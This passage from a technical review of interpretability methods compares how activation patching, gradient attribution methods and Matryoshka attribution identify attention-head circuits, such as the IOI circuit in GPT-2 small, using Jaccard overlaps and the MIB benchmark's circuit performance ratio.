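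They also note that the published circuit for completing a date range with a later year has essentially no heads in common with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda's patching results allow a cleaner comparison, because they used one procedure on both tasks. With logit difference and name or year replacement, they found seven heads for IOI and five for the later year, with none in common. For each task, they also compared replacement with random noise:

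| Comparison of detected heads | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| IOI, replacement and noise | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Later year, replacement and noise | 3/10 = 0.30 |
| IOI and later year, both replacement | 0/12 = 0 |

The heads here meet the requirement that Li and Subramani's mixed circuits fail. This version of the test is easy, since replacement and noise are both forms of activation patching and the two tasks have little in common. But it shows that patching scores for heads can distinguish some tasks.

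Li and Subramani object that studies of shared circuits do not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The objection is strong when overlap is the only evidence. A researcher can answer it by including a task that should not need the algorithm, such as the later-year task, and by predicting what an intervention on the shared heads will do.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

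When two methods disagree, a benchmark offers a way to choose between them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by how well the circuit formed by their highest-scoring components reproduces a model's behaviour. It keeps this circuit intact, gives everything else its value from a corrupted prompt, and measures the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, normalised as in the usual patching score. It repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), and higher is better. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a circuit for overshooting the model as well as for falling short.

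Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep did best. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, later ran many methods on 12 combinations of task and model from the benchmark, scoring heads and MLP blocks. These are some of their CPR values on the validation set. The averages for breaking and restoring come from the 12 individual values:

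| Method | Average | IOI, GPT-2 small | Colour questions, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| RelP with gradients through attention weights | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Breaking one component at a time | 1.15 | 1.55 | 1.42 |
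| Restoring one component at a time | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 1.83 | 2.27 |

On IOI in GPT-2 small, RelP does no better than a random ranking, which scores about 0.25. Letting the gradient pass through the attention weights raises RelP's score to 1.41, as we would expect if RelP misses heads that work by changing where other heads attend. But on IOI in Llama-3.1-8B, the same change lowers the score from 1.11 to 0.41.

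Ordinary gradients can also miss the effect of changing a head's attention. If a head already puts 99% of its attention on one word, a small change in its query hardly moves that percentage, so the gradient is close to zero even when a large change would redirect its attention. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) addresses this by calculating the gradient as if the attention were less concentrated. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, that method averaged 1.31.

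Li and Subramani used five-step integrated gradients, which score at the random level on two of the 12 combinations, both in Qwen2.5. With ten steps, those scores rise to 1.37 and 1.02. Some of the disagreement they found may come from using two weak methods, but weak methods can't be the whole explanation. They found the least agreement in the Gemma models, yet RelP and five-step integrated gradients score almost the same on the colour questions in Gemma 2 2B, at 1.23 and 1.21. Two rankings can contain different components and still do equally well on the benchmark.

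Scores also depend on whether the method scores heads or the connections between components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that RelP scores connections well on the same benchmark. Researchers can combine connection scores into a score for each head, but the result differs from scoring the head directly. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes summing the absolute scores of a unit's connections. If one connection from a head scores +0.5 and another scores −0.5, the head gets a score of 1, although its net effect is zero. Papers may report either number as the head's attribution score.

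CPR has weaknesses as a measure of circuit quality. Half of the area comes from circuits that contain more than half of the model, which are too large to count as explanations. A circuit can also score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Matryoshka's average of 2.06 means that its circuits often favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so they predict the answer well but don't describe the model accurately. Arora and colleagues therefore add a metric based on accuracy that gives small circuits more weight. On that metric, Matryoshka scores 0.48 and ten-step integrated gradients scores 0.47.

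### Agreement on the IOI heads

Arora and colleagues also found that the weaker gradient methods ranked MLP blocks differently from Matryoshka but ranked attention heads similarly. This is the best available reason to think that Li and Subramani's low agreement figures understate agreement about heads, though Arora and colleagues did not run the comparison on Li and Subramani's circuits.

The methods largely agreed on the heads that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. This is fairly good convergent evidence, because the methods differ from each other more than EAP-IG and RelP do. Some use gradients, some patch one component at a time, and others learn a ranking. Matryoshka attribution, for example, repeatedly picks a random number of components to keep, moves the others towards their corrupted values, and adjusts the scores so that the model still ranks the right answer above the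 wrong one. But all the methods used the same pairs of prompts, so they are not fully independent.

The methods disagreed about head 9.6, one of the three name movers. Matryoshka and the other methods that learn which components to keep gave it a high score, as did AttnLRP, a relative of RelP that lets credit pass through the attention weights. Integrated gradients and patching one component at a time scored it among the lowest. Zhang and Nanda's patches detected 9.6 with one corrupted prompt but missed it with another.

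Arora and colleagues don't explain the split, but the methods measure different things. Patching one component lets the backup heads compensate, whereas a learned ranking measures how useful the component is when many others, possibly including the backups, are already corrupted. Head 9.6 could therefore look dispensable when patched alone but valuable in the learned ranking. Patching 9.6 while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs would test this explanation.

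Wang and colleagues listed head 11.2 as a backup name mover, but all the methods ranked it very low. The two findings are compatible, since a backup need not act in the intact model. The methods' agreement is still evidence against 11.2 helping the intact model find the right name.
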